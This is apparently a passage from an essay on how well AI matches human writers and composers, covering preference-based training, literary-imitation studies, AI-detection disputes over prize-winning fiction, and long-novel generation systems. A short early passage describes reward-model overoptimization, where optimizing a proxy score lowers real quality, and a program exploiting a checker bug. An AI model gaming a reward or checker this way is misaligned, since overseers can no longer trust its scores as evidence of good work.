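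Minsky considered a device that can only pick the better of two results. He wrote that it defines no goal, but that a machine can still make progress if the preferences are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. The preferences of a group don't always meet that condition. For example, one reader might rank three essays A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three readers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can represent all three majority preferences.

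Even so, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But training for too long can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict its scores. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. A program whose proofs are checked by Lean does not face this decline unless the program finds a bug in Lean.

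A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller questions. One for medical advice might give five points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and take off three for inventing a dose. Another model then marks each answer against the list. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that training on rubrics beat training on a single overall mark, in the best case by more than a quarter on a test of medical conversations. This is progress in a domain where no program like Lean can check the answers, but it brings back the problem that Autor, Levy and Murnane described, because whoever writes the rubric has to put into words what makes an answer good. That is feasible for advice on chest pain but harder for an essay, which can meet every item on a list and still be dull.

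### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents.

In a larger comparison, the testing organisation METR measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete. In its earlier results on tasks like coding, that time doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found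 none of the new AI tests designed by models useful.

So there was clearly a gap in late 2026, but it's less clear that it was growing. To show that, someone would have to measure performance on both kinds of task repeatedly on a common scale, and open-ended work has no equivalent of METR's doubling time. A count of useful designs will also stay at zero until a model produces its first useful one, even if its earlier designs are improving.

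*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, comes closer to measuring growth. Using OpenAI's data, Naam found that the length of real tasks the company's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. But much of the work inside an AI company is programming, which is fairly easy to check, so the shortfall may have more to do with how messy real jobs are than with how hard they are to check.

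The olympiad results of 2025 are some evidence against a sharp divide between tasks with automatically checkable answers and tasks without them. The gold-level systems wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, which the proof checker Lean can't check. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said at the time that such proofs are hard to verify, and that progress on them meant going beyond clear-cut rewards. Still, a prose proof is either right or wrong, and expert graders mostly agree which. OpenAI was also rumoured in 2025 to have a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every domain, but The Decoder reported the following April that nothing concrete had shipped.

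A model might also improve at open-ended work that has no checker, if the habits it learns on proofs and code carry over. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A program can confirm that the hall, the caterer and the band are booked for the same day, but whether the party was good depends on the guests' opinions.

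## Translation, argument and short literary prose

In most tests of machine-generated language, people read two texts and say which they prefer, because no program can check an essay the way Lean checks a proof.

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate about sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought useful machine translation might be three to five years away. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machine translation was still slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Programs that learned from large collections of existing translations did much better. By the late 2000s free websites were producing acceptable translations, at least for readers who only wanted the gist.

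Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators judge the same material again. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they judged one sentence at a time. When they read whole articles, they preferred the human version, partly because a system that handles each sentence separately may translate the same name in two different ways. Language models, which take in long passages at once, have since overtaken most specialised systems. Even so, Kocmi and colleagues titled their report on the field's 2024 contest *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

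Machines were replacing translators well before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) estimated that the United States would have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of those years came before ChatGPT's release, so many customers evidently accepted translations worse than a professional's because they were free and instant.

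### Conversation, essays and persuasion

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of spotting a machine after five minutes of conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person fond of internet slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Both results exceed the 30% error rate implied by Turing's prediction, though they came about 25 years later than he expected. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so five minutes is not a very demanding test. They were also choosing the partner who seemed more human, who was not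 necessarily the better one to talk to.

The usual threshold for school and university essays is the typical student's work. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted unedited answers from GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. The markers, who did not know about the study, raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions. On average, GPT-4's answers scored about half a grade band higher than those of real students, though they scored lower in the final-year module.

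Persuasion is easier to measure than the quality of an essay, because researchers can ask people's opinions before and after they hear an argument, or count the money they give. In 2019 IBM's Project Debater lost a public debate to the champion debater Harish Natarajan, who won over more of the audience. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That meets the threshold of the best human or comes very close. Some doubt remains because the world's most persuasive person may not be a competitive debater. The result doesn't mean the AI's arguments were better, because bad arguments can also change minds.

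### Imitating fifty authors

Literary prose has no outcome as definite as a donation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did the same task with identical instructions, which contained 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

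Readers then saw a human passage beside a machine passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. Then they trained each copy to reproduce the passages from their summaries. They left out the passages that the writers had to recreate.

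The study reports its results as odds ratios, which make a modest preference look large. Each ratio divides the odds that readers pick the machine's passage by the odds that they pick the human one. Because readers choose between the two, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If they pick the machine's passage 58% of the time, the odds are 58 to 42, or about 1.38, and the ratio is about 1.9. The table's percentages for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios using the same arithmetic.

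| Readers and question | Prompting only: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the model was only prompted, trained readers rejected its prose by almost three to one, while general readers already preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred it, although the trained readers' preference on quality was fairly slight (about 52% to 63%, allowing for the margin of error). The amount of training text made little difference, even though one author had published only two books and another had published 22.

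The fine-tuned models clearly won these blind comparisons against people somewhat better than a typical practitioner. But the results come from only 30 machine passages, one from each model, each compared with three human versions. In rare cases the team generated a new passage to replace one that had copied the original or left out part of the summary. GPT-4o also corrected the grammar and any awkward sentences.

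### Clichés and disagreement

Clichés partly explain why the trained readers changed their minds. Pangram, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages. The more machine-like it rated a passage, the less the trained readers liked it. To find out why, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a language model list possible clichés in each passage, and kept only those that two of the researchers independently accepted. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is not statistically different from zero.

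Fine-tuning does seem to have removed clichés, but the study's summary overstates how much this contributed to the reversal. Clichés and two other measured features together explained only about a quarter of the link. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons readers gave for their choices. Trained readers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives, which are hard to count. General readers more often said that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow, and machine-sounding prose didn't put them off.

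General readers also hardly agreed with one another. The study measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality in the prompted round, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If choices split about evenly, a kappa of 0.08 means that two people reading the same pair agree about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. There were enough general readers to show that their preference for the machine was real, but it was slight and their tastes varied widely. A publisher might care about that preference, but it is weak evidence of which passage was better. The preference was similarly slight in a New York Times quiz mentioned in the study, where 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text.

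The task also left out much of what writers do. The summary supplied the characters, events and point of view, so neither side had to come up with a story, and the author being imitated had already invented the style. Writing programmes teach students to find their own voice, and a student who has done so may be a mediocre mimic of Han Kang. The comparison after fine-tuning was uneven because the model had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers' instructions included only 20 samples. Readers weren't asked to choose between the machine and Han Kang herself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the machine reached the threshold of the best human.

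Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred passages written by a machine. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the purpose of writing was the process and intention behind it more than the quality of the text. The Fields medallists similarly put understanding ahead of solving problems. Both views may be right, but blind comparisons can't test them.

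### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

Chakrabarty and colleagues knew who had written every passage. In two prize disputes in 2026, authorship was the whole question.

In May 2026 the magazine Granta published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. Nabeel Qureshi, a writer who runs a software company, said that ChatGPT had written one of them, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago. In the New Statesman he pointed to its many sentences of the form "not X, not Y, but Z" and to similes that make little sense, such as a girl who "smiled like sunrise over a sink". Pangram's AI-detection software rated the story 100% AI-generated. The company then tested the prize's other regional winners, and its *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026) reports that the software flagged three of the five from 2026 and one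 of the five from 2025. It flagged none from 2012 to 2024, according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026).

Nazir denied the allegation. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), he said a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates almost everything to his phone and edits it lightly. Sharon Aruparayil, another regional winner whose work Pangram flagged, also categorically denied using AI.

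The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month interviewing the winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It chose not to use AI detectors, citing concerns about consent and ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June its director-general, Farook, announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories. Eight days later it named Nazir the overall winner.

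That result stands, but the argument has continued. Granta ended its partnership with the prize. Pangram's chief executive offered to withdraw the accusations if the foundation shared its findings and they convinced him, but the foundation refused, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The entry rules required original work but had no clause on AI, according to Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*. The foundation has since delayed opening the 2027 prize until January while it reviews the rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

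On 6 October Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a father whose passion for exotic fish drags his family into debt. Five days later The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged the entire story except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza said that the story was entirely his own and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis. He told critics who found it unlike his earlier work that writers can change style and improve a great deal in five years.

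The prize's organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. Fleming (2026) reports in *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* that an independent digital forensics investigator also analysed the metadata of his drafts. The review established that he had spent 27 hours on the story, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). In November the organisers confirmed him as the winner, and they regard the matter as closed. The Atlantic defended its article, telling NPR that raising the possibility of AI use was in the public interest because one of the most accurate detectors had rated this story almost wholly AI and all 25 previous winners wholly human.

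### How far to trust a detector

Pangram is much better than the detectors of a few years ago. The company says it wrongly flags one human text in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram*. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no errors on 150 human passages, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm such a low rate. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human texts would make no mistakes on 150 passages about one time in twenty.

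The company also offered a reward for examples of human writing that its software had flagged. InsideHook's *A Case Against Pangram, the AI Detection Software That Works* reports that people had found only one, a 2005 poem by Tao Lin that repeats the same phrase more than 4,000 times. But anyone claiming the reward must show that a person wrote the text, which is much harder for a story from 2026 than for a poem from 2005.

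Random error is unlikely to explain the Commonwealth results. At an error rate of 2%, the chance of wrongly flagging at least three stories out of five is about 1 in 13,000 if the errors are independent. If the flags were wrong, they probably had a common cause. One possible cause is that people who read a lot of machine prose start to write like it. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted by The Week, worries that this is happening to him and rewrites his sentences so that they pass Pangram. Tests on older writing can't rule this out, though it's unclear whether the effect could make a whole story look machine-written.

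Bias is another possible common cause. Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. NPR cites a 2023 study by a Stanford researcher in which many detectors repeatedly misclassified the work of non-native speakers. That study predates Pangram, and most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. The clean scores of earlier Caine winners are also evidence against a general bias towards flagging African writers. However, people can use even an accurate detector unfairly, because they choose whose work to test. NPR notes that all the authors caught up in the year's prize scandals were non-white, and Ellah Wakatama, chair of the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism.

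Detectors also miss machine-written text. Pangram flagged only 3% of the passages by fine-tuned models, and GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged none. Passing a detector is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something, at least if the supposed writer had the skill and money to fine-tune a model. The median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating text with it was about $81.

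A detector analyses only the finished text, while drafts are evidence of how the story was written. Someone could fake drafts, but faking 27 hours of recorded work would be laborious. Outsiders can't weigh the Commonwealth drafts against the scores because the foundation has kept its findings confidential. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns against accusing anyone on a detector's result alone. Neither accusation has been proved, and the published case for each consists of little more than detector scores and critics' impressions of style.

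### If the detectors were right

If a machine did write one of the winning Commonwealth stories, that would be good evidence that expert judges can prefer machine prose when they don't know its origin. Each winner went through at least seven readers over several rounds, so the story would have survived far more scrutiny than a passage in an experiment. It would also be a complete story that competed against people who were free to write in their own way.

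Proof that machines had written three of the five winning stories would not show how much a person had contributed by inventing the plot, rewriting sentences or throwing away a hundred worse versions. It would also be weak evidence of how often machine stories succeed, because nobody knows how many were entered. If machines had written one entry in ten, their stories would have won more than 13 times as often as human ones, but if they had written six in ten, the two would have won equally often.

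Winning a prize also falls well short of matching the best human writers. One Commonwealth judge called Nazir's prose "polished and confident", while Prospect found some of his lines confusing. Qureshi thought the story was not particularly good, though he considered a machine's success with it a milestone. He thinks literature has not yet had its "Deep Blue" moment, because there is still no clear example of a wonderful story or poem by an AI.

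In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram detected most of the prompted prose, which trained readers disliked, but missed the fine-tuned prose, which they preferred. This makes a prize win by a flagged machine-written story harder to interpret, because such a story would probably resemble the prose those readers rejected. For it to win, newer models would have to write better while remaining detectable, a person would have to improve the text, or prize judges would need different tastes from writing students.

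A new French award for fiction written by a language model, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, could provide cleaner evidence. Prospect reports that entrants must submit their prompts and explain their process.

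## Full-length novels

The Prix Pascal accepts manuscripts of 10,000 to 50,000 words, according to UNN's *France has launched an award for books written with AI*. The passages in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues had at most 450 words, and a model that can write a good page may still not be able to write a good book. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, explain that length is a separate difficulty because each new passage has to fit all the characters, events and hints that came before it. These accumulate roughly in proportion to the story's length, so the work of staying consistent grows faster than the text.

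Any two passages in a story might contradict each other, and n passages form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each passage is 1,000 words, a 10,000-word story has 45 pairs and a 100,000-word novel has 4,950. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a contradiction, the story would have about a 4% chance of containing any, while the novel would contain about five on average. This exaggerates the problem, because most pairs of passages in a real novel have little to do with each other, but a story ten times as long still needs much more than ten times as much checking.

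Chess programs can work from a short record of the current position instead of the full history of the game. A novel has no such record, because a detail such as a scar in chapter 2 might decide the plot in chapter 38 or never come up again.

### From a single attempt to a running record

The simplest method is to ask a model for the whole story at once. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of that length on only 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%. Developers can train models to write more in one go, but there is little high-quality novel-length writing to train them on.

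Another method is to have the model write an outline and then one chapter at a time. This makes it much easier to reach the required length, because the model never has to produce more than a chapter at once. But the outline can't include details the model makes up while writing the chapters, such as the colour of a character's eyes.

A rolling summary partly fixes this. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far, then uses it and the outline to write the next chapter. But details can change with each rewrite. In one of Wan and Chen's examples, a magic stone sings when the hero meets each of two companions. The summary later changed the singing to humming and stated that the stone had never sung for him, and the next chapter described it as singing for the first time in ages. In another story, a videotape harms only people born after 1990, so birth dates matter.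 The summary changed a doctor's birth year from 1961 to "approximately 1963", and near the end she gave her birth date as 6 February 1963. By then the summary was more than 4,000 words long, so it had room for the correct year.

The alternative is an explicit record whose entries the model can change one at a time. An earlier system, DOME, stored a story's facts as a network of people, things and relationships, and needed about 3,500 calls to a language model to produce one 10,000-word story. NSTAgent, which Wan and Chen presented in September 2026, keeps a simpler record and needed 68 calls.

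### How NSTAgent keeps track

NSTAgent is software that directs an existing language model and requires no further training. Its record has three parts:

- **Characters.** Each has one entry giving their location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and physical or emotional condition.
- **Past events.** These are things that have happened, may matter later and don't appear in the outline.
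- **Unmet promises.** These include planted clues, unanswered questions and confrontations that the story has led readers to expect.

The model then works through the book as follows:

1. It writes a premise and an outline, which gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. The outline doesn't change after this.
2. Before each chapter it receives the original request, the outline and the record, but not the earlier chapters. It can reread up to three of them and run up to five searches.
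3. It writes the chapter. The software rejects any draft more than 20% too long or too short.
4. It can correct up to three factual errors, in this chapter or earlier ones.
5. It updates the record. A character's new entry replaces the old one, new events and promises join their lists, and promises that the chapter has kept come off.

At the end of one 110,700-word story, the record listed 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 unmet promises. The record was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length, so it condenses the story far less than a chess position condenses a game.

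A record can also preserve mistakes. In a horror story by NSTAgent, a bishop was named Armitage in the opening chapter but became Haldane a few chapters later and kept the new name. The rolling-summary version of the same story used one name throughout.

### Counting contradictions

Wan and Chen measure consistency as contradictions per 10,000 words:

D = E / (W / 10,000)

Here E is the number of contradictions and W is the number of words checked, so 6 contradictions in 8,000 words give a D of 7.5. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, does all the judging and has to quote both conflicting passages.

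This judge overlooks more as stories get longer. In an early trial it read complete stories and reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000. The density had roughly halved, probably because the judge missed more and not because the writing improved. Wan and Chen therefore had it count only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking those words against everything before them. (Abandoned plot threads are an exception, and count wherever they occur.)

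To test this procedure, the researchers planted 120 blatant contradictions, some between passages about 100,000 words apart, and the judge reported every one. They also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, but the judge wrongly flagged 19 of them. It often counted a single error several times. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than the totals.

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
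|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

*Contradictions per 10,000 words; lower is better.*

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods did equally well at 10,000 words, but NSTAgent did much better at 100,000. Its rate was only slightly higher at the longer length, which is good evidence that an explicit record helps with the length problem. The ability to reread, search and correct earlier chapters also helps. At 20,000 words with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the record raised the rate from 8.4 to 9.4, while removing this ability raised it to 9.8. A 100,000-word story cost about $1.32 to generate.

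A rate of 7.2 would mean about 70 contradictions in a 100,000-word novel, if its ending is typical of the rest. Some of those would be false alarms, and nobody knows how a published novel would score, because every story in the test came from a language model. Human novelists also contradict themselves. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in the leg in the next, and readers have forgiven the mistake. So having few contradictions makes a book easier to follow, but it is only a small part of what makes a book good.

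The same judge also rated the stories' quality, giving NSTAgent's about 9 out of 10 at every length. These scores are hard to treat as a measure of literary quality, because the rolling-summary stories scored nearly as well and the judge comes from the same model family as one of the two models that wrote the stories.

A novel can also be consistent but repetitive. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Magnet in which a separate program plays each character and proposes that character's next action. A critic reviews the proposals, and a narrator turns the best ones into prose. The characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps, so the system replaces any goal they haven't reached by then. The goals began to repeat after about 40 steps, so every 40 steps the system moves the story to a new area of life, for instance from a conflict at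 work to one in the family. This keeps things happening, but changing the subject at fixed intervals is a poor substitute for developing the plot.

Two language models acted as editors for Magnet's stories of 50,000 to 60,000 words. They made an average of 86 criticisms per story, compared with 201 for stories that a single model wrote without the system. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of 320 criticisms without knowing which method had produced each story, and agreed with 268. The check shows that most of the criticisms were fair, but not what the models missed or whether anyone would enjoy the books.

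### What readers made of whole books

Human judgements of novels take a long time to collect. At 250 words a minute, reading two 90,000-word novels takes about 12 hours. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgements of short passages, and the same number of comparisons between novels would take about 131,000 hours of reading.

Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, considered it impractical to pay people to evaluate full-length novels, so they collected 340,000 Goodreads reviews of 600 new novels. Among the qualities of the books themselves, plot and characters mattered most to readers' overall ratings. Language models were an unreliable substitute for the readers. The commercial models gave the same novel noticeably different scores from one run to the next, even on settings meant to remove randomness, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. Scores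 varied less between runs for short stories.

Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had people rate machine-written books, mainly to check that the text was reasonable before using it to test detection methods. Ten language models produced 325 books, averaging 49,000 words each, for about $530 in total. Each model wrote an outline and then continued the book piece by piece, using a running summary. Ten volunteers from the researchers' university judged ten of the books, one from each model. They rated five passages sampled from each book, then answered five questions about the book overall, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

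The passages scored 4.3 for coherence, 4.3 for fluency and 3.6 for engagement. The books as a whole scored 3.8 for coherence, 3.5 for engagement and 3.3 for complexity. Each book's overall scores are multiples of half a point, so each book probably had only two readers. The drop in coherence is consistent with length being a separate difficulty, but with so few readers it could easily be chance.

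Those readers also hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was only 0.17. Shetty and colleagues point out that 70% of ratings were within one point of each other, but two people choosing at random among 3, 4 and 5 would come that close 78% of the time. The high averages therefore show that the volunteers mostly found the text acceptable, but give little indication of which books were better. Only four of the ten books were labelled "Literature & Fiction".

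None of these studies includes a blind comparison of whole novels. The volunteers had no human books to compare with the machine-written ones, and the Goodreads reviewers knew whose novel they were reading. So there is decent evidence that machines can produce acceptable work at this length, but not that they match a typical published novelist.

### Prize-winning and withdrawn novels

Several novels written with AI help, or suspected of it, have reached publishers and prize juries. Rie Kudan's case involved the least help and is the best documented. In January 2024 she won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, for *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*. She said that about 5% of the short novel came word for word from ChatGPT. She used that text for the replies of a chatbot in the book. Her prize is evidence that a good novelist can use machine prose, including its blandness,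 but not that a machine can write a novel.

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* before the publisher Hachette took it on. In March 2026, after readers accused Ballard of using AI, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. Ballard denied writing the book with AI and said that someone she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it. If she is right, AI was used to edit a story that a person had already written, and it's unclear how much it changed.

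The best-selling case is *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), a first novel by the Haitian-born Quebec writer Thélyson Orélien about a teacher who flees Port-au-Prince. Boréal published it in Quebec in March 2026, and Grasset in France in August. It won the retailer Fnac's novel prize on 21 September, according to Bouhadjera (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien*. Within hours, an anonymous X account posted results from the AI detector Pangram, which rated the novel "100%" AI, according to Western Standard's *New major literary prize for novels written with AI*.

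A month later his publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him. Blick's *L'éditeur de Thélyson Orélien estime que l'IA a été utilisée* carries a news agency report that Boréal believes he used AI to write the novel. Boréal's own statement, quoted in PressAfrik's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, says only that AI played a part in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the publisher that he had never used it to create the book. An outside analysis of the working drafts had found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files. Boréal added that it didn't know how much AI had contributed and would probably never find out. It has stopped reprinting the novel and won't publish any more of his books.

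Orélien has said that AI did not create a single sentence of the book. After the break with Boréal, iefimerida's *Βραβείο Πασκάλ* reported that he said he wrote the book himself and used tools, as one does when translating. His statements and Boréal's are largely compatible if he used AI for research or corrections. Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* points out that the tags alone can't show whether a program looked something up, corrected a sentence or wrote a chapter. Boréal hasn't said what the tags were, which software left them or who did the analysis.

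The dates are also in dispute. On the Montreal station 98.5 FM, the journalist Hugo Meunier said that Orélien claimed to have submitted the manuscript in 2019, while Boréal says it received it in 2025 (98.5 FM's *Les Éditions du Boréal se séparent de l'auteur*). In Bouhadjera's account, Orélien says only that he finished a first version in 2019, which wouldn't conflict with a submission in 2025. Drafts helped to clear the winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes, and a 2019 draft that resembled the published book would do much to clear Orélien, because no language model of that time could have written it. But on 17 October he stopped working with Boréal on documenting how he had written the novel, and he lost his publisher as a result.

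Boréal's evidence comes from drafts, so it is stronger than a detector score, but it supports only the claim that Orélien used AI in some way, not Pangram's "100%". People certainly did some of the work. In *L’affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise*, Crouzet (2026) cites the head of Boréal as saying that the manuscript went through about five months of editing.

### Sales, prizes and literary quality

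Orélien's novel won a major prize and had sold 83,713 copies in France by 11 October. Even assuming that AI wrote a large part of it, the prize and sales are weak evidence of whether a machine can write a good novel.

About 25,500 of those copies, or 31%, sold in the two weeks from 28 September, after the accusations had become national news. Some of these buyers were presumably curious about the accusations. Others had bought the book earlier as the work of a man who knew the places he described. Boréal had also sold the rights to many foreign publishers before the book appeared, which gave it much more publicity than most first novels get. Anyone judging whether a machine has met the survey milestone of writing a bestseller will have to decide how much of the book the machine must write and whether readers have to know about its role.

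The prizes are just as hard to interpret. The Goncourt academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, dropped the novel from its list on 25 September, four days after the Fnac win. It cited suspicions of AI use and Orélien's admitted plagiarism in earlier articles. Neither reason concerns how well the book reads. The novel was still among nine candidates for the Renaudot, another leading prize, when Boréal made its announcement.

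Critics' opinions are closer to a judgement of quality, but these were not blind either. A reviewer for Le Devoir had called it an exceptional first novel before it went on sale. Crouzet suspects that the foreign deals, which the review mentions, had already influenced her opinion. He also notes that opinions of the text changed while the text stayed the same. Franceinfo's headline *Je l'ai beaucoup aimé, j'assume de le proposer* indicates that some booksellers continued to recommend it. AI's share of the prose is unknown. If it was large, the early praise would show that machine writing can satisfy professional readers over a whole novel, at least after human editing.

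The Prix Pascal avoids part of this problem because its entrants must disclose the model and the prompts they used. Three technology entrepreneurs launched it in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’*. Entries closed on 30 November. A jury of five or six writers, critics, philosophers and publishers was due to choose a winner in December from a shortlist of ten, and the winning entry gets published.

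Prompts alone won't show how much of a book the machine wrote. Entrants could hide their own rewriting to make the machine look better, or exaggerate it to get more credit. The competition also accepts only work written with AI, so the result won't show whether the winner is better than what people write unaided. Even the maximum of 50,000 words is short for a novel. The 100 human books that Shetty and colleagues used for comparison averaged 88,000.

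The shortlist could still be the basis of a proper test. Someone would have to mix it with ten unpublished human manuscripts of similar length, hide the names and find people willing to read up to a million words each.

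## Songs and symphonies

Computers wrote music before they could play chess well. In 1957, around the time of the first complete chess program, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson of the University of Illinois finished the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that most historians count as the first score by an electronic computer. Herbert Simon mentioned that computer's music in his speech that year.

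Hiller and Isaacson had the computer guess and check. To write a simple melody, it worked roughly like this:

1. It drew a random number that stood for a note.
2. It tested the note against rules of counterpoint, the traditional craft of combining melodies. Some of these rules forbid awkward leaps, for example.
3. It kept the note if it passed, and drew another if it failed.
4. If nothing fitted, it threw the melody away and started again.

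A program that checks each note as it writes does far less work than one that checks only whole melodies. If one in three random notes passes the check, the first program tries about 36 notes to complete a twelve-note melody, while the second has to write about 530,000 melodies to find one without a mistake.

Each of the four movements was a separate experiment. The first dealt with simple melodies, the second with four voices at once, and the third with rhythm, loudness and playing instructions. In the fourth, the computer chose notes using probabilities that depended on what came before.

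The computer could easily and reliably check a melody against the rules of counterpoint, but it had no such test for what listeners care about, since a melody can obey every rule and still be dull.

### Recombining Bach and Chopin

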